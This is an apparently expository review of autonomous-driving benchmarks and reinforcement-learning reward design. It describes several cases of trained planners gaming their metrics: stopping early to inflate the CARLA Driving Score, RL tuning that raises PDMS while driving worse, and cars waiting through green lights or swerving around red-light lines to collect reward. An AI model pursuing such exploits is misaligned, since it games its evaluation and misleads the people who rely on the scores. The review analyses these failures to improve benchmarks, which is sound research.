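In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a planner that takes a target reward as input and generates plans to match. They found that high-reward plans tend to lie right at the edge of what the collision and road rules allow. Without safeguards, raising the target reward made the plans less safe in exchange for more progress, and the planner's overall performance fell. They fixed this by giving the planner, during training, the time of any collision or road departure in each plan, and by adding noise to the reward values.

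### Stopping early to raise the Driving Score

The CARLA simulator's public leaderboard tests planners over whole routes. Its Driving Score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction:

Driving Score = route completion × p₁ × p₂ × …

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists penalty factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* includes penalties for running out of time and for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic.

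A planner that hits two vehicles and finishes the route scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If both collisions happen in the second half, the planner would have scored higher, 0.50, by stopping halfway. A planner that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route also scores 0.50.

If vehicle collisions come at an even rate of k per route, a planner that stops after a fraction x of the route scores about

x × 0.6^(kx),

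which is highest at x = 1/(k × ln(1/0.6)), or about 1.96/k. Stopping early therefore pays once a planner averages more than two collisions per route. At ten collisions per route, the best choice is to stop after a fifth of it, for a score of 0.072. Finishing would score 0.006.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, tested this on their own planner. They estimated that infractions multiplied its score by 0.43 for every kilometer driven. At that rate, the formula gives the highest score on routes of about 10.3 kilometers when the car stops after 1.18 kilometers. They set the target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometers and changed nothing else about the driving.

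| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Driving Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 5.10 |
| Test town left out | No | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Test town left out | Yes | 10.9% | 3.73 |

The score more than tripled in one case and rose fivefold in the other, because the car parked on the road. The leading entries on the official leaderboard also completed at most 18.1% of the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not. Low completion alone is weak evidence of this, since the simulator also ends a route when a vehicle gets stuck or strays too far from it. But the CARLA team confirmed the tactic when it announced a new version, writing that participants had figured out over time that ending the simulation early was the best way to get a high score.

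Version 2.1 replaced the multiplied penalties in March 2025. The new penalty, set out in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ × number of infractions of type j),

where cⱼ reflects severity. If infractions come at an even rate and their weighted total over the full route is s, stopping at x scores x/(1 + sx). This always rises with x, so it pays to keep driving.

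The revised formula can still reward stopping early when the danger is concentrated later in the route. A planner that reaches the halfway point without an infraction scores 0.50 if it stops there, but less if it continues and accumulates a weighted infraction total above 1. Each additional infraction also reduces the score by a smaller percentage as the total grows. Raising the weighted total from 0 to 1 halves the score, but raising it from 9 to 10 cuts it by only 9%, whereas the old formula took off 40% for every vehicle collision. A developer with a poor planner therefore gains relatively little by preventing a few of its crashes.

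Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed penalizing infractions per kilometer instead of the total number. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this penalty on long routes. Another remedy is to shorten the routes. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, has 220 routes of about 150 meters, each with one dangerous situation, so infractions have less distance to accumulate.

### Does a higher PDMS mean better closed-loop driving?

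Each NAVSIM plan lasts four seconds and other road users do not react to it, so a planner with a high PDMS may not do well in continuous driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Bosch study, collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Planner | Collision avoidance (NC) | TTC | Progress (EP) | PDMS | Driving Score |
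|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |

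The rank correlation between PDMS and Driving Score was 0.90, where 1 means that both rank the planners in the same order. For progress alone it was 0.83, and for collision avoidance only 0.45. In a separate set of seven planners, displacement error had a correlation of −0.36 with Driving Score. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should go with a higher score, but one this weak could easily be chance.

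PDMS therefore looks like a much better guide than displacement error, but the comparison covers only eight planners. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.53 to 0.98 for PDMS, 0.30 to 0.97 for progress and −0.37 to 0.88 for collision avoidance. The last two intervals overlap too much to tell which is the better predictor. Removing just one planner, SafeDrive, also raises the correlation for collision avoidance from 0.45 to 0.67.

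SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, yet it fell from third place on PDMS to fifth on Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, saying that the planner avoids other road users so strongly that in closed loop it misses gaps in traffic, runs out of time and is penalized for driving too slowly.

Their own data give this explanation limited support. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtook it in the rankings. The Driving Scores in the table also come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Caution may still have hurt SafeDrive when other vehicles reacted to it, but chance or differences in training could also explain the drop. Driving Scores vary by about five points between runs of the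 same planner, and SafeDrive was seven points behind Hydra-NeXt.

Wang and colleagues also found that NC × DAC × EP, without TTC or comfort, ranks the eight planners as accurately as full PDMS. They suggest using simpler formulas for ranking but keeping the other terms for diagnosing faults. Using the short formula as a training target would be riskier. TTC adds little to the ranking partly because all eight planners score between 92.9 and 97.2 on it, and a training target without that term would not penalize a planner for falling below that range.

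The relation between PDMS and Bench2Drive results can also differ by type of improvement. *DriveMind* (2026) describes a planner that maintains an estimate of the surrounding traffic. This feature raised PDMS only from 78.2 to 81.0 but improved Bench2Drive results by substantially more. Driving Score is also a simulator score, and it rewards route completion, which may be one reason NAVSIM's progress term correlates with it. A strong correlation between the two does not show that either predicts injuries.

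### What PDMS fails to register

Wang and colleagues compared finished planners. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, asked what happens to a planner's driving when its developers optimize the score. Zhu and colleagues, from the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs, divide scoring into four steps:

score = G(h(m(T(u)))).

The planner outputs a path u, and the controller T turns it into motion. The benchmark measures that motion (m), converts each measurement into a subscore (h), and combines the subscores (G). A difference between two plans can disappear at several of these steps.

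Driving direction does not affect the final PDMS because its weight is zero. To show this, Zhu and colleagues took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 meters at the same speed. They kept 42 pairs in which both plans avoided collisions, stayed on the road and made nearly equal progress. In each pair, one plan drove against traffic, for 8.8 meters on average. The mean difference in PDMS was 0.00002. When they multiplied the whole score by a term for driving in the correct direction, the wrong-way plans lost 0.80.

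At the third step, NAVSIM reduces its comfort measurements to a pass or a fail. Only 0.14% of 291,504 results failed, so the comfort term rarely distinguishes one plan from another. The planner DiffusionDrive v2 chooses among 800 candidate plans, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, two or more candidates tied for the best PDMS, NAVSIM's overall score. Peak sideways accelerations among the tied plans ranged from about 1 to 6 m/s².

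Some differences between plans are lost even earlier, when the controller smooths the plan before NAVSIM measures the motion. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans before they reached the controller, removing at least 70% of the heading jitter, PDMS changed by less than 0.01. They also replaced the pass-or-fail comfort term with three continuous ones. DiffusionDrive v2 still outscored its smoother predecessor with all three, because these terms also measured the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

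### Planners after reinforcement learning

An insensitive score allows driving to get worse but does not cause it to, so Zhu and colleagues checked for a decline by comparing published planners before and after reinforcement learning (RL). They used the released software without retraining it. For DiffusionDrive, they compared the first version, trained by imitation, with the second, trained with RL. In the table, higher is better for PDMS, direction and lane keeping, and lower is better for jitter.

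| Planner | PDMS | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
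| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Every planner's PDMS rose. The two ReCogDrive planners and DiffusionDrive also drove in the wrong direction more often, kept to their lanes less well and planned much more jittery paths. Qwen-Drive's driving-direction score fell by so little that the drop could be due to chance.

NoRD improved on most measures, so tuning to PDMS doesn't necessarily worsen the aspects of driving that PDMS leaves out. NoRD started from a much lower score and had more to gain from driving better in general. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths that people have driven, which may have kept it from planning strange ones, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

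NoRD's average progress score rose by 0.09, mainly because its plans became safer. NAVSIM counts progress as zero when a plan hits someone or leaves the road, and 92.3% of NoRD's plans passed those two checks, up from 81.7%. Among the plans that passed, progress stayed almost the same, and NoRD's plans became slightly slower and shorter.

Optimization can have the same effect without training. TOAD searches for a plan with a high predicted score while the planner is running. On the difficult scenes, one round of search raised the PDMS of the plan with the highest predicted score by 0.008 but lowered its direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD also penalizes discomfort and departures from the planner's original proposals, so it doesn't necessarily use that plan. After ten rounds, the plans it used scored 0.931 for direction, compared with 0.906 for the plans with the highest predicted score.

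PDMS is also becoming less able to distinguish the best planners from human drivers. The recorded human drives average 0.946 on NAVSIM's main test, and DrivoR, the planner that TOAD builds on, scores 0.948, though few people would conclude from this that DrivoR drives better than a person.

Results on a second benchmark were mixed. Plan-R1, a planner trained with RL on a reward close to nuPlan's closed-loop score, raised that score from 0.855 to 0.889, stayed on the road more often and planned steadier paths. Its peak jerk along the road (the rate at which its acceleration changed) rose by 18%, while its comfort term stayed about the same. The higher peak, 0.9 m/s³, was still far below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13, so passengers might not notice the increase.

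### Gains that depend on the controller

All of NAVSIM's scores assume one controller. To find out how much this matters, Zhu and colleagues ran the planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the vehicle moves. Each planner made a new plan every half second for four seconds, in 288 scenes chosen because another planner had failed in them. In one condition, NAVSIM's controller and a simple car model determined how the vehicle followed each plan. In the other, called playback, the vehicle moved exactly as planned. Other road users repeated their recorded movements in both conditions.

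| Planner | PDMS with the controller | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD (before and after search) | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

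Reinforcement learning (RL) improved the results of both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive when the controller was in use, but worsened them under playback, which runs without the controller. With the controller, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 before RL to 27 after it. With playback, it rose from 26 to 111.

The harm came from replanning. When Zhu and colleagues had the vehicle follow Qwen-Drive's first plan for all four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the score by only 0.005. But with playback and a new plan every half second, the vehicle kept speeding up. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the RL version's plans had the vehicle slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. By then the planner had made a new plan, which usually set a higher speed for that moment than the old one had. All seven new plans revised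 the speed upward in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with only one scene before RL.

In one scene, chosen as an illustration, the vehicle accelerated from 11 to 38 mph in four seconds and left the road. A test that scores one plan at a time can't detect this pattern, because each plan includes a slowdown that the vehicle never reaches. The average upward revision was 0.6 meters per second with the controller and 2.2 without it. This is consistent with the controller damping the surges before they build up, but Zhu and colleagues stress that they have not isolated the cause.

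Of the two conditions, the one with the controller is closer to a real car, which cannot jump to whatever speed a plan requests. Zhu and colleagues accept that the benchmark is not at fault when a controller makes a planner work well. But a real car's controller differs from NAVSIM's, and these planners' gains may depend on the controller they trained with. The experiment doesn't show how they would perform with another controller, in traffic that reacts, or on a road. A developer could at least repeat the comparison with the controller the vehicle will use.

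### NAVSIM v2 and pseudo-simulation

NAVSIM's second version addresses several of these problems. It adds checks for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping, along with further comfort checks. It also tests whether a planner can continue from where its first plan leads, a method called pseudo-simulation that Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues proposed in 2025.

*CLOVER* (2026) describes how NAVSIM multiplies two scores to get a planner's final score. The first score is for the planner's initial four-second plan. For the second, the planner makes a new plan in each of a set of follow-up scenes, which are prepared in advance and start from different places the vehicle might have reached. NAVSIM averages the scores for these new plans, giving more weight to scenes that start close to where the first plan ended. For example, if a planner's first plan drifts toward the curb and scores 0.9,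 and its plans in the follow-up scenes that start near the curb score 0.5, its final score is 0.45.

On NAVSIM's 450 difficult scenes, three of the four RL planners that Zhu and colleagues tested this way lost their advantage:

| Planner | Change in PDMS after RL | EPDMS with follow-up scenes | Agreement between successive plans (EC), first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.105 | 0.278 → 0.270 | 0.764 → 0.329 |
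| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.079 | 0.263 → 0.255 | 0.769 → 0.204 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.063 | 0.303 → 0.306 | 0.813 → 0.342 |
| NoRD | +0.152 | 0.178 → 0.257 | 0.604 → 0.653 |

The EPDMS changes for the first three planners are small enough to be due to chance, while NoRD kept a clear gain. The new test therefore distinguishes the planner that improved broadly from those that improved mainly on the old formula.

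However, these planners had trained on PDMS or a close variant, so the result shows that EPDMS can expose tuning to a different score. It is weaker evidence of what will happen once developers tune to EPDMS itself. In one encouraging early sign, average direction compliance on the original scenes rose slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944, when TOAD searched for plans that score high under the new rules.

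The new formula still has several weaknesses. EC has a weight of only 2 out of 16, so a planner can fail it and make up the loss by raising progress from 0.6 to 1. The direction check does not cover intersections. Comfort is still pass or fail, and NAVSIM still measures it after the controller has smoothed the motion.

*Adaptive-WAM* (2026) explains that NAVSIM v2 also cancels a penalty when the recorded human driver committed the same violation. This makes sense when the driver crossed a line to get around a parked truck, or when a map error makes correct driving look illegal. But if the human ran a red light, a planner that also runs it is not penalized.

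Pseudo-simulation takes less computation than full closed-loop testing because NAVSIM prepares the follow-up scenes once and reuses them for every planner. But these scenes can't cover everything a planner might do. If a plan ends far from all the prepared starting points, NAVSIM scores it using scenes that the vehicle would not have reached. One follow-up is also too short to reveal a fault like Qwen-Drive's, which built up over seven successive plans. The other road users still don't react to the vehicle.

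## Reward functions in reinforcement learning for driving

A benchmark score such as PDMS can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), but many researchers write their own reward function. This function gives the driving system points or penalties after each step of a simulated drive, often ten times a second.

### Paying for outcomes and paying for means

The sum of the rewards over a drive is its return:

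G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest average return. A true reward measures the outcomes people want from a drive, such as arriving, hurting nobody and obeying the law. Reward shaping adds points for behavior that designers expect to help, such as staying in the center of the lane or far from other cars. Designers use shaping because outcomes come late. A ten-minute drive at ten steps a second has 6,000 steps, and a crash at the end is not enough to identify which of them caused it.

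Rewarding a means to safety, such as staying centered in the lane, can make driving less safe. Suppose a car loses 0.1 points per step for each meter it is off-center, and 150 points for a collision. At ten steps per second, moving one meter to the left for three seconds to give a cyclist more room loses 3 points. The move therefore raises the car's expected reward only if it lowers the risk of a collision by more than two percentage points. A penalty for fuel use could also discourage a useful maneuver, but fuel has a real cost, so skipping the maneuver is worthwhile if the designers have weighted fuel and collisions correctly. Being off-center does no harm in itself, so nothing is gained when the car gives up safety to stay centered.

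Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving and found reward shaping in 13, with two more debatable. The shaping included rewards for passing other vehicles and penalties for changing lanes, deviating from straight steering, or having the turn signal on. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers in detail, including eight of the 13 that used shaping. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or showed that it left the best policy unchanged.

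Designers can guarantee that with a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. They give each situation a potential Φ, for example the progress made so far, and add

F = Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward at each step. Over a whole drive these terms cancel, except for the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential is zero wherever a drive ends, shaping adds the same total to every drive from the same starting point, so it can't change which drive scores best. A car that drives toward its destination and back again gains nothing.

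Other researchers favor less restricted shaping. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, such as a low time-to-collision (TTC). The continuous penalty applies to danger before a crash, but the car can improve its score in the same ways it could improve a conflict count. Abouelazm and colleagues also found two publications that penalize hard braking and warn that this may conflict with safety.

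### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that designers can make without running any particular learning algorithm. Failing some of them shows a flaw in the reward, while failing others is only a warning.

| Check | Example of a failure in driving | Flaw or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for staying centered outweigh safety | Flaw |
| Wrong order of preference | A crash scores higher than staying parked | Flaw |
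| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than staying parked even with a crash every few kilometers | Flaw |
| Loopholes | The car circles to collect progress points | Flaw |
| Missing attributes | No term covers comfort, so the car jerks its passengers around | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost term both charge for the same dent | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | Researchers adjust the weights until one algorithm drives well | Warning |
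| Incomplete description | A paper doesn't state what ends a drive | Warning |

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues used trial and error to design their reward functions. This approach can fit the reward's weights to one algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. Researchers often train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and the extra optimization may produce behavior that didn't appear in the shorter trials. Outsiders would have trouble spotting such problems, because only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully described its reward, discounting, time steps and conditions for ending a drive.

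### How many crashes a reward tolerates

Suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a 1 km trip and 0 for staying parked. Crashing halfway earns 50 points for progress, minus a penalty C, so crashing scores higher than staying parked if C is below 50.

Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine published reward functions, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. One of the seven was published with the CARLA simulator in 2017. It gave one point per meter of progress, and Knox and colleagues report that its largest penalty for collision damage was 0.00002 points. A drive that ended in a crash halfway along a 1 km route would therefore score about 500 points.

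If C is above 50, there is some crash rate at which driving and staying parked tie. Let p be the chance of completing the trip. They tie when

100p + (1 − p)(50 − C) = 0,

which gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100. That ratio is the number of completed trips per crash. Each completed trip is 1 km long and each crash adds another half a kilometer, so the distance per collision at the tie is

(C − 50)/100 + 0.5 = C/100 km.

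| Collision penalty C | Distance per collision at which driving ties with parking |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 km (every trip ends in a crash) |
| 100 | 1 km |
| 10,000 | 100 km |
| 50 million | 500,000 km |

Kalra and Paddock give a national rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 850,000 km. If a trip earns 100 points, the crash penalty would have to be 85 million points to match that rate.

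By this measure, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- to 17-year-old American. The strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for such drivers. Their estimate is rough because they multiplied the crash rate of 16- to 17-year-olds by 37 to allow for alcohol, but an error in it could hardly account for so large a difference. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

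Even a reward function that ranks parking above a crash can be very lenient about crashes. One for crossing intersections gave 1 point for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second, so waiting out the 20-second limit scored −1. Ignoring the time spent crossing, a car that crossed successfully 4.5 times for every crash would earn the same average reward as one that always waited.

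Even with C = 100, the car scores more for every crash it avoids, so the tie does not predict how often the trained car will crash. The size of the penalty matters when avoiding a crash means giving up points elsewhere. A crash halfway through the trip scores C + 50 points less than completing it. At C = 100, any gain above 3 points therefore outweighs an extra 2% risk of a crash. At C = 50 million, the same 3 points offset an extra risk of only one in 17 million.

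Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the weights by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometer of travel is worth $1 and deaths are the only cost, driving and parking earn the same reward at one death per 11.6 million km. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of one death per 148 million km, so a reward with defensible prices could favor driving over parking even when the car's death rate is nearly 13 times the human rate. Parking is a lenient standard, so a developer should also compare the car with a person driving the same trip.

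### Why a large penalty can teach a car not to move

If a developer sets the collision penalty C to 50 million, training may fail. Suppose an untrained car crashes on half its trips. Its average score is about −25 million per trip, while staying parked scores 0. The car would have to reach 500,000 km per collision before driving scored above 0. Learning algorithms improve a policy through small changes, and almost any early change toward driving lowers the score. The algorithm may therefore settle on staying parked, where the car gathers no experience that could improve its driving.

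Rare crashes also make the score noisy. Suppose a car averages one collision per million kilometers, twice the distance at the tie. About 99% of batches of 10,000 trips contain no crash, and their average score is 100. One crash lowers a batch's average to −4,900. Most updates therefore contain no direct information about crashes, and a single crash dominates a few of them.

Knox and colleagues propose two remedies, but they did not test either. One is to start from a policy that already drives fairly well, which imitation learning can provide. The other is to start with a low collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

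Another remedy is to penalize standing still. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) includes a small penalty per time step to discourage stalling. But Abouelazm and colleagues point out, as does Gu (2024) in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, that such a penalty can make crashing preferable to waiting when an obstacle blocks the only route. One reward function from 2019, listed by Knox and colleagues, subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, which ends the drive. Without discounting, a car that waits behind the obstacle loses as many points in ten seconds as it would by hitting it, and five times as many by the 50-second time limit.

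### Loopholes that trained cars have found

Driving in circles to collect progress points is a common example of a reward loophole, used mostly as an illustration in driving research. Knox and colleagues include a drawing of it and cite agents that looped in other tasks. They saw no blatantly catastrophic loophole in the driving papers, perhaps because researchers had already removed any by trial and error.

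Abouelazm and colleagues found two publications whose reward functions penalize a speed of zero. A car could avoid that penalty by creeping at walking pace, but this is an inference from the formula, not an observation of a trained car.

Jaritz and colleagues (2018) rewarded cars in a racing game for speed along the track and penalized them for distance from its center. They reported that the cars always tried to stay in the center and partly for that reason did not take the best path around the track.

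Cars have also learned to collect reward by standing still. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues trained cars in CARLA with the reward function from Roach, an RL planner published in 2021. The function rewards a car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, some cars learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward during the next red one. Most training runs got past this, but the final cars still slowed down as they approached green lights. In one example, a car went from 4 to 3 meters per second, presumably to improve its chance of catching a red light.

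In another case, cars learned to get around the penalty for running a red light. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, represented each light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalized cars for crossing it on red. Some cars drove around the line by moving into the oncoming lane, which had no line.

This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected in CARLA. The other 84% came from a difference in definitions. In training, a car was not penalized if it had crossed the line before the light turned red, but CARLA penalizes a car that has not yet fully entered the intersection. Without the recordings, all 110 violations could have seemed to have the same cause.

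The cars in Sisask and colleagues' study also ignored stop signs. The map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu, the Estonian city where the researchers plan to use the system, so the reward included no penalty for driving through a stop sign. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The violations resulted from missing map data rather than from the cars exploiting a loophole in the reward. The cars had mostly learned to yield because the reward penalized collisions, but nothing in it made them stop at an empty intersection.

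### Route completion as the main reward

Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's detailed guidance with a simpler reward:

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

The soft penalties p lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the points the car gets while it is, for example, speeding or driving uncomfortably. Major infractions end the drive, and a collision or red-light violation also deducts T = 1 point. The whole route is worth only 100 points, so the car can't keep gaining points by waiting at traffic lights.

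The comparison of the two rewards used CARLA's Driving Score, with each result averaged over five training runs. Mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps used for each update, mattered greatly.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (detailed guidance) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, cars trained on the Roach reward stood still on many routes while earning points for correct position and orientation. With each reward at its better batch size, the scores were 38 and 34. Scores varied between training runs by a standard deviation of 3 for CaRL and 7 for Roach, so chance could explain the difference.

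The main advantage of the simpler reward is that it works with the large batches needed for efficient training. With 300 million samples, CaRL reached a Driving Score of 64, while Roach scored 22 with its original settings and 10 million samples. Jaeger and colleagues also gave CaRL a wider view of the road and made other changes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone. PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules and extra information about the test scenarios, scored 73. It drove more slowly than CaRL and hit other vehicles about half as often.

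CaRL's reward also closely follows the formula for Driving Score, so a high Driving Score is partly a result of training on the metric. The reward fails the parking check, since a crash halfway along the route scores 50 − 1 = 49. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the crash penalty T small so that a policy early in training isn't worse off for starting to drive. A car that crashes mainly loses the points it could have earned on the rest of the route, so a crash near the destination loses it little more than 1 point.

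### Self-play with randomized rewards

GIGAFLOW, a 2025 study from Apple, trained a driving policy through self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars in the simulation and learns by driving among copies of itself. The reward had many terms, and GIGAFLOW drew their weights at random for each car and gave them to the policy as inputs. Some simulated drivers therefore put avoiding collisions above almost everything else, while others nearly ignore collisions. After training, the developers choose the weights for the car to use. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), this moves the design problem from the reward to the range of weights.

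The results don't show that simple rewards are better. On nuPlan with reacting traffic, Jaeger and colleagues report scores of 93.1 for their best version of CaRL and 93.8 for GIGAFLOW. CaRL used a thousandth of the samples, but the two needed similar computing power because GIGAFLOW's simulator is so fast.

GIGAFLOW also shows that a policy can drive much more safely than its reward requires. Sisask and colleagues based their reward on GIGAFLOW's. In their version, a car earns 0.25 points at each of up to eight waypoints, and the highest collision penalty at 10 meters per second is 2 points. Ignoring the smaller terms, finishing scores 2, staying parked scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −1. Driving scores the same as parking if the car crashes once per trip length, or about every 400 meters. Yet GIGAFLOW reportedly drove more than three million simulated kilometers between incidents of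 hitting something or leaving the road. Its weights may have differed from theirs, but hardly by enough to explain such a large gap. In the simulator, a skilled policy can usually avoid a crash without giving up much else.

Models trained with similar rewards can still drive very differently. Sisask and colleagues' two models had Driving Scores of 29 and 30 on a CARLA benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their models were about a tenth the size and had not trained on CARLA's maps. GIGAFLOW also ran almost no red lights, although, as far as Sisask and colleagues know, it modeled and rewarded traffic lights in much the same way as theirs did.

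Cars trained in self-play may also learn to rely on other cars driving as they do. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested planners with a simple and a complex reward. With the simple reward, at-fault collisions were close to zero among copies of the planner but more frequent among vehicles following the Intelligent Driver Model. The gap was larger with the complex reward. A very low collision rate in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how a car will do among human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving like a model trained on human behavior to try to reduce this problem. That reward could also teach the car people's bad habits.

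### Rewards learned from human preferences

Researchers can train a reward model on human judgements to capture qualities of good driving that fixed rules miss. DriveCritic, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues survey, uses people's choices between pairs of paths to train a model that processes images and text. Other methods use such choices to adjust the planner directly, making the chosen path more likely and the rejected one less likely than under the original planner.

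These choices may not determine how large the crash penalty, C, should be. Nearly everyone prefers a completed trip to staying parked, and staying parked to a crash. In the 1 km example, any C above 50 fits that ranking, so a reward model fitted to the same answers could end up with a penalty of 51 or 50 million. To narrow that range, people would have to compare risks, such as staying parked against taking a trip with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, which many would find hard to judge.

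Learned rewards can also inherit faults from their data. IRL-VLA trains its reward model on EPDMS labels, so the model will probably miss whatever that score misses. TakeAD builds preference pairs from takeovers, so what it learns depends on when the human chose to intervene. DriveDPO adds a rule-based safety score because a human-like path can still be unsafe. Yang and colleagues warn that when a reward combines several sources, the planner may raise the total by exploiting an easy component. These risks are plausible, but the documented loopholes in driving come from hand-written rewards.

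Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward without knowing the true goal. Designers can still apply some of the eight checks, for example by using the reward model to score a completed trip, a parked car and a crash.

### Checking a reward formally

Designers can also test a reward mathematically before training. Gu uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a mathematical model can reach. The reward takes the form of an automaton with four states. In normal driving, the rewards for safety, comfort and progress all rise steadily. If the vehicle gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton moves to a state in which the safety reward falls and the other two stop rising. In the two remaining states, the comfort or the progress reward falls. The model checker then tests whether

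w₁ × safety + w₂ × comfort + w₃ × progress ≤ 0

holds in every reachable state where the vehicle is too close. If it doesn't, the program can return a sequence of events in which comfort and progress outweigh the danger, and the designer can correct the weights.

A similar test on the 1 km trip would reject any C below 50, and so catch the error that Knox and colleagues found in seven reward functions. But it would accept C = 50, at which a car that crashes on every trip scores the same as one that stays parked. The designer would need a separate condition based on the tolerated crash risk, such as C ≥ 50 million.

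Gu's tool can also compute a safety shield, a set of actions that never lead to a collision or a road departure in the model, however the modeled obstacles move. The learning algorithm chooses only among these actions, so safety no longer depends on the size of the collision penalty. Computing the shield for one left turn at an intersection took about 30 seconds on a laptop, but the time grows exponentially with the maneuver's duration. The guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate. When Gu made the vehicle's sensing less precise and less frequent, some simulated vehicles came closer to an obstacle than the safe limit, even with the shield.

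## Combining metrics so that each limits the others

A reward function must reduce a whole drive to one number, but a developer deciding whether to release new software can compare several metrics. The argument for using several is that a change that improves one in the wrong way should make another worse. For example, raising the braking threshold lowers the hard-braking rate but makes the vehicle miss more real threats, and a developer who counts both will notice.

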